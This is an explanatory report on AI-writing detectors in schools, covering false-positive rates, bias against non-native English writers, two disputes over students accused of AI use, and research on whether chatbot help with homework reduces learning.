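share of flagged essays that are honest = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bc]

Running every essay through a mediocre detector works worst in a class where few students cheat, because a larger share of the flagged essays will be honest. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 16 of those and 49 honest ones, so three-quarters of the flagged essays would be honest.

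False positives also add up over time. If an honest student hands in 30 essays a year and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. At the rate Nakajima and Mizuno found for Pangram, 1 in 5,000, it is 0.6%. Both figures treat the essays as independent, but a detector that wrongly flags a student once will probably do it again because of the student's style. At the 1% rate, fewer than 26% of honest students would then be flagged at least once in a year, but a few would be flagged repeatedly, which might look to a teacher like growing proof.

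An essay is more likely to be AI-written if the teacher already has some reason to doubt it, such as a citation to a book the student can't discuss. A flag on that essay is therefore stronger evidence than the same flag from a check of the whole class. If the teacher's only reason is that the essay sounds too polished, the flag adds less, since the detector may have flagged it for the same reason.

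## False flags on non-native English writers

Because detectors judge style, people whose writing resembles a chatbot's can expect more false flags. DeJager gives an average false-positive rate of 61.3% for non-native English writing, but doesn't give the date of the test, the names of the detectors or the number of essays. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported the figure in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran their tests in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

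### The Stanford test

Liang and colleagues at Stanford University took 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum. Students had written them for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. For comparison, the researchers took 88 essays by US eighth graders from a public dataset. They ran both sets through seven detectors: Originality.ai, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, a checker from Quill.org, and one that OpenAI had built to recognize text from its older model GPT-2.

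On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the US ones. (The preprint has 61.22%; the published version has 61.3%, the figure in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023).) All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 (98%) were flagged by at least one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly attributes the 98% to a single detector. That figure is closer to the risk a student would have faced from a suspicious teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay.

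### Why simple English looked machine-written

Liang and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. People writing in a second language tend to know fewer words and use common ones, so their text is predictable, which many detectors of the time treated as a sign of AI. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that "complex and fancier words" made detectors more likely to classify text as human-written. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

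To test the explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and simplify those in the US essays.

| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays | 61% | 12% (richer vocabulary) |
| 88 US eighth-grade essays | 5% | 57% (simpler vocabulary) |

The first row is stronger evidence than the second. ChatGPT had rewritten the US essays, so some of the flags in the second row may have been correct. In the first row, ChatGPT's edits should have led to more flags but led to far fewer, so an honest student could have avoided an accusation by using AI. That drop is hard to explain unless the detectors were reacting to plain wording, though ChatGPT may also have changed grammar and sentence structure, so vocabulary may not be the whole cause.

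### What 91 essays can and can't show

The 61% is based on only 91 essays, so its margin of error would be up to 10 points even if they were a random sample. But the gap between the two groups was 56 points, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The choice of essays is a bigger problem. All the TOEFL essays came from one website in one country, and nothing shows that they were typical even of Chinese students' writing. The two groups also differed in more than language. The US writers were about 13 and answering different questions, while TOEFL candidates are usually older and may have rehearsed a standard structure. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found that such conditions can affect scores on their own. When the same AI model wrote Russian texts on the same task under differently worded instructions, the scores changed on all four measures of "machine-likeness",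 though not all in the same direction. The experiment varied the instructions only for AI-written texts, so it supports the objection by analogy.

The detectors were also old even by 2023 standards. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that most relied on GPT-2, and they describe their work as a pilot study that needs larger and more varied samples.

### The same essays with a newer detector

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested Liang's essays on Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the US ones. In 2023, even the best of the seven detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays.

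This is the most direct update to the 61.3% figure, and it shows a large improvement but a bias that would still be unacceptable in a school. With only 91 essays tested, the true rate for similar writing could be from about 16% to 33%. It could also be higher for essays the detector has never seen, because Liang's data have been public since 2023 and a developer could have trained on them. Al Ali and colleagues picked Plagramme because it did well on their documents, so other products may do worse.

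The perplexity explanation did not hold up as well. The TOEFL essays were still more predictable than the US ones, but within each group Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to predictability. Something else about the TOEFL essays was triggering Plagramme, and the study doesn't identify what.

The pattern disappeared in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native-speaking schoolchildren, because misspelled words and wrong endings are hard for a language model to predict. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 non-native essays and 1 of 100 native ones. A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable and mistakes make it less so, and in Czech, which has complicated word endings, the mistakes had the larger effect. If the same applies within English, a student who writes short, correct sentences might be more likely to be falsely flagged than one who makes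 a mistake in every line.

### Larger tests

ETS, which runs the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, has far more essays to work with. In a 2024 paper, ETS researcher Jiang and colleagues reported that the detectors they built to identify GRE essays written by ChatGPT were close to 100% accurate. They found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers, which is good evidence that bias isn't inevitable. But ETS built those detectors for essays from its own exam, while a detector sold to schools must handle everything from lab reports to book reviews.

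The best test on schoolchildren is *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, by Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025). They ran 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 through 16 publicly available detectors. Of these essays, 10,664 were by English learners, students whom schools class as still learning the language. Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher AI scores on average, but the difference was usually small. Being a learner made a statistically significant and meaningful contribution to the errors in only four detectors.

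The table shows those four and the three most accurate detectors. Accuracy here is the chance that a detector gives a random AI essay a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Accuracy | How much higher learners scored |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| BiScope (trained on essays) | 0.81 | 0.016 |
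| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.48 | 0.180 |
| Zippy | 0.26 | 0.135 |

The three detectors with the largest gaps identified AI text poorly, and two of them did worse than guessing. A detector that can't recognize AI text has to be responding to something else, and simple English is a likely candidate. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to be less biased, though the relationship was moderate.

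Seven detectors flagged at least one group of non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, but only one did so for White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because the data included 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, and a real difference is harder to detect in a small group.

Stowe and colleagues fairly criticize the Stanford study for its sample of 179 essays, but they are wrong that it doesn't identify its detectors. In the study, Liang and colleagues list all seven with the date they used them.

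Other results are mixed. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) tested detectors on essays by 2,569 people, nearly all of them Asian learners of English, and on AI imitations of them. English proficiency affected every detector's accuracy, but some were more accurate for learners than for native speakers. Binoculars, for example, was right about 95% of the time for people learning English as a foreign language and 90% for native speakers. Those figures combine false flags with missed AI essays, so they don't show how often honest students are falsely flagged. Also, only 73 of the writers were native speakers.

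The Brighter Side of News describes a study in *PeerJ Computer Science* in which the most accurate detector was also the most biased, and non-native authors fared worst. So a school can't assume that an accurate detector will be fair to non-native writers.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared each of 135,389 documents by non-native writers with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, rather than comparing groups of people. On documents from 2018 to 2022, editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%. This suggests that non-native-sounding English alone does not explain the false flags, because editing should then have reduced them for every detector.

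The 13 detectors' false-positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes are partly due to the method, since Park and colleagues converted very different scores to one scale and used the same threshold for all of them. The study also had no native writers for comparison, and one of its three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Still, a non-native writer's risk of being falsely flagged clearly depends a great deal on which detector the teacher uses.

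None of these larger tests covers Pangram or Turnitin. Pangram's single false flag on Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 abstracts is indirect evidence of how it treats non-native writers. They don't break the result down by language, but many scientists write in a second language. If non-native speakers wrote even a fifth of the abstracts, and the one false flag was theirs, their rate would be about 0.1%. But published abstracts have usually been corrected several times, and a tenth grader two years into learning English writes very differently.

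### Disability, race and grammar software

For autistic writers, most of the evidence is anecdotal. A professor and a student have each described false accusations they attributed to an autistic style of writing. Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley collected these accounts in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, then ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

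The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to 4 or 5 extra false flags per 1,000 posts. Chambers and Kelley could only infer who was autistic from where people posted, and results from a 2019 detector are weak evidence about current ones. The same detector, or a closely related one, flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' unedited documents. With that detector, the kind of text affected the rate of flags far more than whether the writer was likely to be autistic.

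Evidence on students with disabilities in general is just as thin. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors on US students' essays. Three showed modest differences by disability, in inconsistent directions, and the fourth showed a larger one. But the paper sometimes says its measures show success at catching AI text and sometimes success at recognizing human text, so readers can't safely convert the results into false-positive rates. It also groups all disabilities together, which would hide a problem specific to, say, dyslexia. All three researchers work for the company behind Grammarly, whose customers have an interest in the results.

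In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among White or Latino ones. In Stowe and colleagues' test, however, most detectors were less likely to flag essays by Black students and more likely to flag those by Asian and Pacific Islander students. If both results are right, the difference in accusations may have more to do with whom teachers suspect than with the detectors.

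The evidence that writing software causes false flags is strongest where AI rewrites whole sentences. In an exchange of letters in a dermatology journal, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of human-written letters after ChatGPT had polished them for readability. The rate was about the same for authors in the US and in three Asian countries. Their critics, Du and Koga (2025), point out in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* that detectors had classed 97% to 100% of the unpolished letters as human. They add that an author at a US hospital may well have grown up speaking another language.

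A detector can thus treat two groups alike and still harm one more. Suppose half the English learners in a school use AI to translate or polish their sentences, but only a tenth of the other students do. If the detector flags 80% of the essays written with this help and 1% of the rest, it will flag about 40% of the learners and 9% of the others. Whether those flags are false depends on what the teacher allowed. Karr and colleagues see a particular risk for learners who use AI to translate.

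Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use increases false flags. Isley and colleagues tested detectors on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as AI use. Pangram's rate was also much higher when they counted its "mixed" labels.

None of these studies looks separately at students who accept only spelling and comma corrections from a program like Grammarly. Such small changes should matter less than a full rewrite, but we don't know how much less.

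### Quoting the 61.3% today

The 61.3% figure is accurate for the seven detectors tested in March 2023 on 91 essays by Chinese students, but it is not a reliable error rate for detectors in use now. On the same essays, a newer product's rate was less than half as high, and in the larger tests the gap between English learners and other students was usually small or absent.

Detectors can still be biased against non-native writers. Plagramme flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin said its own analysis found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Plenty of homework is shorter than that.

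A school could estimate the false-positive rate for its own students by running the detector on essays that its English learners wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the detector flagged none of 300 essays, the school could be fairly confident that the rate for similar writing was no higher than about 1%.

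## Two disputes over students accused of using AI

A false flag harms a student only if a teacher acts on it. DeJager's article in Fortune cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of teachers used AI detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, ran the survey. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) give the results for 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, who answered online between June and August 2025. All taught in public schools, according to CDT's press release.

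CDT asked teachers how often they used a detector to determine whether students' work was AI-generated. Besides the 43% and the 27%, 29% had never used one. The published chart doesn't define "regularly," so the 43% could include both a teacher who checks every essay and one who checks two a month. CDT used quotas and weighting to make its sample match teachers nationally, and even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

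*More Teachers Are Using AI-Detection Tools* (Prothero, 2024) reported that 68% of 460 teachers in an earlier CDT poll were using detectors in December 2023. That figure may include occasional users, which could explain why it seems much higher than the 2025 figure. The 2025 figure is 70% if it includes teachers who had only tried a detector. In the 2023 poll, 78% of teachers said their school approved of detectors, but only 28% had received guidance on how to respond if they suspected a student of using ChatGPT. At least half of the teachers therefore had their school's approval to use a detector but no guidance on how to respond to suspected use.

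Some districts pay for AI detection software. Broward County Public Schools in Florida has a three-year contract with Turnitin for more than $550,000, NPR reported in December 2025. That is about 80 cents a year for each of its 230,000 students. NPR doesn't separate the cost of AI detection from that of Turnitin's plagiarism checks. Shaker Heights, a district of about 4,400 students outside Cleveland, pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year to cover 27 teachers, or roughly $207 each.

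### A 30.76% score in Maryland

The same NPR story describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old junior at Eleanor Roosevelt High School in Maryland. By then she had been accused of using AI on three assignments in two classes that school year. One assignment included a description of the music she listens to. In September her teacher messaged her a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI.

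Ostovitz replied through the school's online platform that she hadn't used AI, and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher didn't answer and lowered her grade. In mid-November her mother, Stephanie Rizk, met the teacher, who said they had never seen the message. According to Rizk, after the meeting the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. Rizk thought the teacher had jumped to a conclusion early in the year, before learning how well her daughter could write.

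The district, Prince George's County Public Schools, told NPR that the teacher had used the detector independently and that the district doesn't pay for such software. It also said it advises staff in training not to rely on detectors, because multiple sources have documented inaccurate and inconsistent results. The district declined to make the teacher available for an interview, so most of the story comes from the student and her mother. NPR doesn't report whether the teacher restored the grade or how the other two accusations ended.

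The score was a poor reason to lower a grade even if the detector was accurate. If 30.76% was the probability that AI wrote the text, then by the detector's estimate Ostovitz was more than twice as likely to have written it herself. Edward Tian, GPTZero's co-founder and chief executive, told NPR that a GPTZero score under 50% means the text is more likely human. NPR doesn't name the detector used in this case, and some detectors report how much of the text looks AI-written. If this one did, it had flagged about a third of the assignment, which might justify a question but not a penalty.

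Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. At three assignments a week over a 36-week school year, that would be 54 hours. The routine also means that an honest student chooses words to avoid being flagged. A student who had copied from a chatbot could follow the same routine, so a clean result is weak evidence of who wrote the essay.

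### The history project in Hingham

In the second dispute, *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued school officials in September 2024. The fullest account of the case is *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* by Levenson (2024), the federal magistrate judge who heard the parents' first request.

In fall 2023 the student was a junior in Susan Petrie's AP US History class. Petrie assigned a research project linked to National History Day, a student contest. The student and a partner chose to make a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The project had six graded parts, including notes, a draft script and the final work.

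When the pair submitted the script through Turnitin, the software flagged parts of it as AI-generated. Petrie then opened the document's revision history, using a browser extension that records edits, time spent and pasted text. It showed that the students had pasted in large portions of the script. The student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. Petrie also ran the script through two more tools, which Levenson calls "Draft Back" and "Chat Zero" and describes as AI detectors. (A handout from the school describes Draft Back as an extension that captures students' work as they write, so it probably wasn't a detector in the usual sense.)

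The footnotes were stronger evidence against the students than the software results. The first cited a nonexistent book, *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by "Robert Lee," and the third cited another nonexistent book by "Jane Doe." Petrie testified that at least three books in the source list could not be confirmed as real.

Petrie showed the student the Turnitin and revision results on December 20, 2023. The next day the student admitted to Andrew Hoey, who ran the district's social studies department, that Grammarly had generated ideas and portions of the script, which the student had pasted in. In a later meeting the student described the prompt. The script cited various sources but didn't mention Grammarly.

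The school gave the student a Saturday detention and zeros on the notes and the script, which were worth 20 and 30 points. It let the student start again alone on a new topic, and the student scored 65 on the final project. The student's grade for the year was a C-plus. Petrie calculated that it would have been a B-minus if the school had graded the notes and script on quality alone. The National Honor Society, a club for high-achieving students, also turned the student down at first.

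### "Not expressly prohibited"

The parents argued that the school had punished their child for breaking a rule that didn't exist. Education Week (2024) reported that, according to their suit, Hingham High had no AI policy in 2023–24, and neither the teacher nor the assignment materials prohibited students from using AI. Their lawyer, Peter Farrell, said in WBUR's *A Hingham high schooler was punished for using AI* (2024) that schools "need to get with the times." The parents also pointed out that the school added AI to its student handbook the following year.

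They were right that the 2023–24 handbook didn't mention AI. But it defined cheating to include "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" and banned passing off another author's language as one's own. The student had also attended a lesson on AI in the first week of English class. Its handout told students not to use AI unless a teacher permitted it and to cite it whenever they did. Petrie said the history class had permission to brainstorm with AI but not to use it for the notes, script or final project.

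The student testified to having thought the English lesson applied only to English. Some slides supported this by referring to "this class," though others referred to schoolwork in general. The parties also disputed whether a link to the contest's rules worked. Levenson was unpersuaded, partly because the student hadn't asked Petrie about any of this, and partly because, months before the suit, the student had described the English lesson to the acting superintendent as "an academic honesty point" about being open about AI use.

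Another argument was that copying from AI can't be plagiarism because AI isn't an "author." Levenson answered that the Bible, *Beowulf* and the works of Homer have uncertain authorship, and students still can't copy them without attribution. Levenson also cited earlier rulings that schools may punish misconduct that no written rule specifically forbids. The lack of an AI policy, common at the time, therefore doesn't prevent a school from disciplining a student.

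The parents' argument was easier to reject because the student had pasted in whole passages. If the student had written the script and used Grammarly to smooth the sentences, the handbook's definition of plagiarism would have been much harder to apply. The student could also more plausibly have been honestly confused about what the permission to brainstorm allowed.

### What the court did and didn't decide

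On November 20, 2024, Levenson denied the parents' request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. They wanted the court to clear the disciplinary record and raise the grade to a B in time for college applications. Levenson had to estimate whether they were likely to win the case, and thought they weren't.

Their claim rested on due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the government. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *Goss v. Lopez*, a public school that suspends a student for up to ten days must explain the accusation and let the student respond. Levenson doubted that zeros and a detention required even that, but found that Hingham had done both. The parents also claimed that the discipline itself was unconstitutional. That claim required them to show conduct that "shocks the conscience," and Levenson saw no wrongdoing by the school.

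The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of AI detectors. Levenson didn't endorse the detectors in the order, and didn't need to decide whether they were accurate because nobody disputed that the student had used AI. The parents admitted in their filing that the student had used it for an outline and research.

The same reasoning might not protect an innocent student either, so for most students the school's own procedure matters much more than the courts. Levenson quotes an earlier ruling that due process doesn't guarantee "satisfactory, or even correct, outcomes," and notes that the parents cited no case giving a student a constitutional right to a particular grade. If Ostovitz had sued over one lowered grade, she might well have lost too, even though the evidence against her was far weaker.

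Farrell said the case would continue and that the two sides had not yet exchanged evidence, according to Meyer (2024), in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*. Farrell also suggested that the suit had pushed the school to admit the student to the honor society within a week of the hearing. Levenson dates it to October 8, two weeks before the October 22 hearing but three weeks after the parents sued, so the suit could still have played a part.

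Searches turn up no later ruling or settlement. Laird and colleagues called the suit "pending" in October 2025, but their source was a news article published before Levenson's order, so their description is weak evidence that the case was still open.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) separates the question of what a student did from the question of whether it broke the rules. Ostovitz and her teacher disagreed about what she had done. The Hingham student had admitted using AI, so that dispute was mostly about whether doing so broke the rules.

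| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | The wording resembles AI text | The student writes that way, or used AI only to polish |
| Revision history | When text went into the document, and in what size of block | The student drafted it elsewhere and pasted it in |
| Nonexistent sources | Nobody read the books cited | The student invented them without AI |
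| Mismatch with earlier work | The student probably had help or changed style | A parent or tutor helped, or the student improved |
| Admission | Which tool the student used, and for what | The student confessed to end the matter |

The revision history was strong evidence in Hingham, but the 52 minutes alone were weaker evidence than they might seem, because the student's partner could have done more of the typing. A large paste can also be innocent if a student likes to draft in another program. Hingham's English handout addressed this with instructions to do all writing in the assigned Google document and not to paste in blocks of text.

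A rule like that can make a big difference. Suppose 100 essays have been flagged and 20 of them are honest, as in the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false-positive rate. If 90% of the students who copied from AI pasted in a large block, that is 72 essays. If only 5% of honest students did so, that is one more, and about 1% of the essays with both warning signs are honest. But if half the honest students draft elsewhere and paste, there are 10 such essays, and the honest share is 12%. (The pasting rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the class.)

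A second detector adds much less evidence than a revision history, since both detectors rely on the wording and may make the same mistake. The extra detectors in Hingham added little, and the different detector that Ostovitz asked for might not have cleared her. A revision history showing an hour of typing and revising would have been better evidence in her favor. It wouldn't have been proof, because a patient student can retype a chatbot's answer and make a few changes while typing.

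A student's admission to using Grammarly doesn't show whether it corrected sentences or generated them. GPTZero flagged an English assignment by Zi Shi, a junior at Shaker Heights High School whose first language is Mandarin, and the teacher suggested that Grammarly might be the reason. Shi told NPR that Grammarly had only cleaned up the writing. The Hingham student had used it to generate sentences, which teachers learned by asking about the prompt.

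Schools can also build a case without a detector. The law firm Steptoe describes a suit by Yang, a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over alleged AI use in an exam. The professor's evidence was that the answers didn't match Yang's earlier writing and included ideas the class hadn't covered. A court dismissed the suit because Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The student won in the Adelphi University case, where the professor had used a detector. Two cases are too few to show that the detector made the difference, and the Minnesota ruling was based on procedure.

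### Whether to use detectors at all

John Grady, who teaches language and literature at Shaker Heights High School, runs every student essay through GPTZero. If an essay scores above 50%, Grady checks its revision history. If the history shows little time and few edits, Grady asks the student to explain. Students who admit using AI have to rewrite the essay for less credit. A score of 30.76% would not have led Grady to check the revision history.

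Grady estimates that about 75% of the students who used AI admit it when asked. Asking them is therefore useful, but the estimate doesn't measure the detector's accuracy, because Grady can't be sure which of the others are lying. An honest student may also prefer a rewrite to a long argument with a teacher.

Unlike in the Maryland case, a teacher at a middle school in Maine suspected a student before running a detector. The student's answers about Supreme Court cases didn't match earlier work, and the student confessed after the teacher ran the detector. The principal, Shawn Vincent, told Prothero that the teacher had used the detector as the "decider." The suspicion came from knowing the student, which Rizk thought was missing in Maryland.

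The companies themselves recommend this caution. Tian told NPR that GPTZero's result should not be "the final smoking gun." Turnitin tells schools on its website not to use its detector as the sole basis for action against a student, and it says scores of 20% or lower are less reliable. This advice is sensible, but it leaves teachers to judge whether a student cheated, and many have had no guidance on how to do that. The warnings also don't protect students whose teachers haven't read them.

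Talking to a student about suspected AI use can also do harm. In CDT's 2023 poll, 40% of teachers said a student had got into trouble for how they reacted when a teacher or principal confronted them about AI. A falsely accused student who reacts out of fear or anger could end up with an offense on their record for that reaction.

Critics would prefer that schools not use detectors. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity at British University Vietnam, calls them "not fit for purpose" because he found that Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing. That verdict is too broad for the best current detectors on unedited text, but reasonable for essays that students have polished with AI or disguised. Carrie Cofer, an English teacher in Cleveland, ran a chapter of her own dissertation through GPTZero and got an AI score of about 90%. She is helping the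 Cleveland district write its AI policy and would oppose buying a detector, partly because students will find ways around it.

Broward still uses Turnitin even though it knows the software makes mistakes. Sherri Wilson, the district's director of innovative learning, says it saves teachers time and is for conversation and feedback, not grading. The district also says the software helps it meet the requirements of the International Baccalaureate and Cambridge programs, whose teachers must confirm that work is the student's own. Both programs told NPR that they don't require detectors.

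Cleveland and Prince George's County don't pay for AI detectors, but that doesn't prohibit teachers from using them, and Ostovitz's teacher found one anyway. To stop such accusations, a district would need a rule against penalizing a student based on a detector score alone, and someone other than the accusing teacher to hear the student's reply.

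## Whether students learn less when AI helps with homework

Whether a student was allowed to use a chatbot doesn't determine how much the student learned. The staff who told DeJager they had noticed less critical thinking, and the students who told RAND that AI harms it, were reporting their impressions. Experiments that test students after they use AI give better evidence, and their results depend heavily on what the students had the AI do.

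### Why homework can improve while learning falls

Suppose a ninth grader has ten word problems on ratios. Working alone, the student takes 40 minutes and gets six right. With a chatbot, the student gets all ten right in ten minutes. The higher score shows what the student can do with the chatbot, but learning is a change in what the student can do alone. The student may well learn more from the 40 minutes. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) notes that practice tests and exercises like homework improve memory more than passive study does.

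Suppose two students both hand in ten correct answers. One asked a chatbot to explain the first problem and solved the rest alone, while the other pasted all ten problems into it. On a test that allows the chatbot, both will probably get ten again, but without it the first student might get eight and the second four.

The timing of the test matters too. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning* gives the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well and soon forgets the material. The same 2026 paper describes undergraduates who gave each other better feedback with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once they lost the AI. Researchers also need a comparison group, because a student's score doesn't show what that student would have scored without ever using AI.

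### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in fall 2023. They were in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty classrooms, and had four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

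One group practiced without AI. Another used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give teacher-designed hints and not to give away the answer. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The table sets the scores of the group that practiced without AI at 100.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
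| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

If students without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 on both the practice work and the exam, students using the plain chatbot would have averaged about 44 on the practice work and 25 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch." PsyPost reports that students copied wrong answers and misjudged how much they had learned. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores and avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced alone. The experiment is evidence that giving students hints is safer than giving them answers, but not that an AI tutor improves learning.

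To compare results from different tests, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who used the tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than students who used the plain chatbot. The tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, so the plain chatbot lowered scores by about the same amount. A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 43rd percentile.

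The experiment covered one subject at one school, and students took each exam in the same session as the practice, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. It also used GPT-4 in 2023, which made far more mistakes in high school math than current models do. Students who copy from a current chatbot would probably get even better practice scores, but they still wouldn't work through the problems themselves, so better answers alone are unlikely to remove the harm. However, a current model may explain things better to students who ask.

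### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

The OECD published the results of PISA 2025 in September 2026. According to *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took the test. Students reported how often they used chatbots to summarize assigned reading, to do preliminary research, to draft text for written assignments, and "to help me learn."

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 14% of students across OECD countries said they never or almost never used AI for any of these. The other 86% include students who used it once or twice a year, much as the College Board's 84% includes those who answered "rarely." About one in five used it almost daily, and 46% used it at least weekly to help them learn.

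Students who never or almost never used AI to draft assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The Star equates the 28-point gap with about a year and a half of teaching. In *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the OECD estimates that students gain about 20 points in a year of school, but it advises caution in using that figure.

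The results differed for students who used AI "to help me learn." Those who did so weekly scored about the same as non-users, while daily and occasional users scored lower. For summarizing and research, non-users scored highest, but students who used AI between once a month and twice a week outscored those who used it once or twice a year.

If AI simply harmed learning in proportion to use, the students who hardly used it should have done better than the weekly users, but they did not. The groups probably differ in other ways as well.

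### Why PISA can't show that AI caused the gap

The OECD adjusted the scores for students' socioeconomic status, but not for their earlier grades or how hard they worked. Frequent users tended to come from better-off families, whose children usually score higher, so family background is unlikely to explain why daily users scored lower. If anything, the adjustment should have widened the gap.

Struggling students may turn to AI more often. Imagine that AI has no effect on learning, that struggling students average 440 points and that everyone else averages 520. If 49% of daily users were struggling and only 14% of non-users were, the two groups would average 481 and 509, exactly the scores in PISA. (The 440, 520 and two percentages are invented.)

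It is unclear whether weaker students use AI more. The College Board found that regular AI use was slightly more common among students with better grades. In Strömberg and colleagues' Chinese data, students whose exam scores were in the top third before AI became common were 3 percentage points more likely to start using it than those in the bottom third. But neither result is about daily use for drafting assignments, which a student might resort to after falling behind. Daily users in PISA reported more curiosity than occasional users, which doesn't fit the idea that they are simply lazy.

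The OECD says its PISA results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use." But Fortune's article on the results, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), says AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills." Scores were falling long before ChatGPT. Average reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012, and math fell especially sharply after 2018. Between 2022 and 2025, reading fell by another 14 points and math by 9, while the science average did not change.

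The steady science average doesn't prove that AI is harmless. If a fifth of students used AI daily and each lost 28 points because of it, the average would fall by only about 6 points, and better teaching could offset that. PISA is even less informative about American students, because the OECD advises particular caution with the US questionnaire results.

### Large losses in China

Strömberg and colleagues avoided some of PISA's problems by following students over time. They used up to 30 months of exam results and homework records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The researchers then compared the change in each user's scores with the change among students who never used it, so a student who had always done badly wouldn't make AI look harmful.

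Homework scores rose by 18% within about six months of students first using AI, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20%. The average loss on high school and college entrance exams was about 7%, but among students who had used AI for two years or more, it reached 24% on the high school exams and 18% on the college exams.

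Most of the loss was among the 81% of AI users who appeared to be having a chatbot do their homework. They finished faster than the fastest students without AI and got high scores. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little on exams, even though their homework scores also rose.

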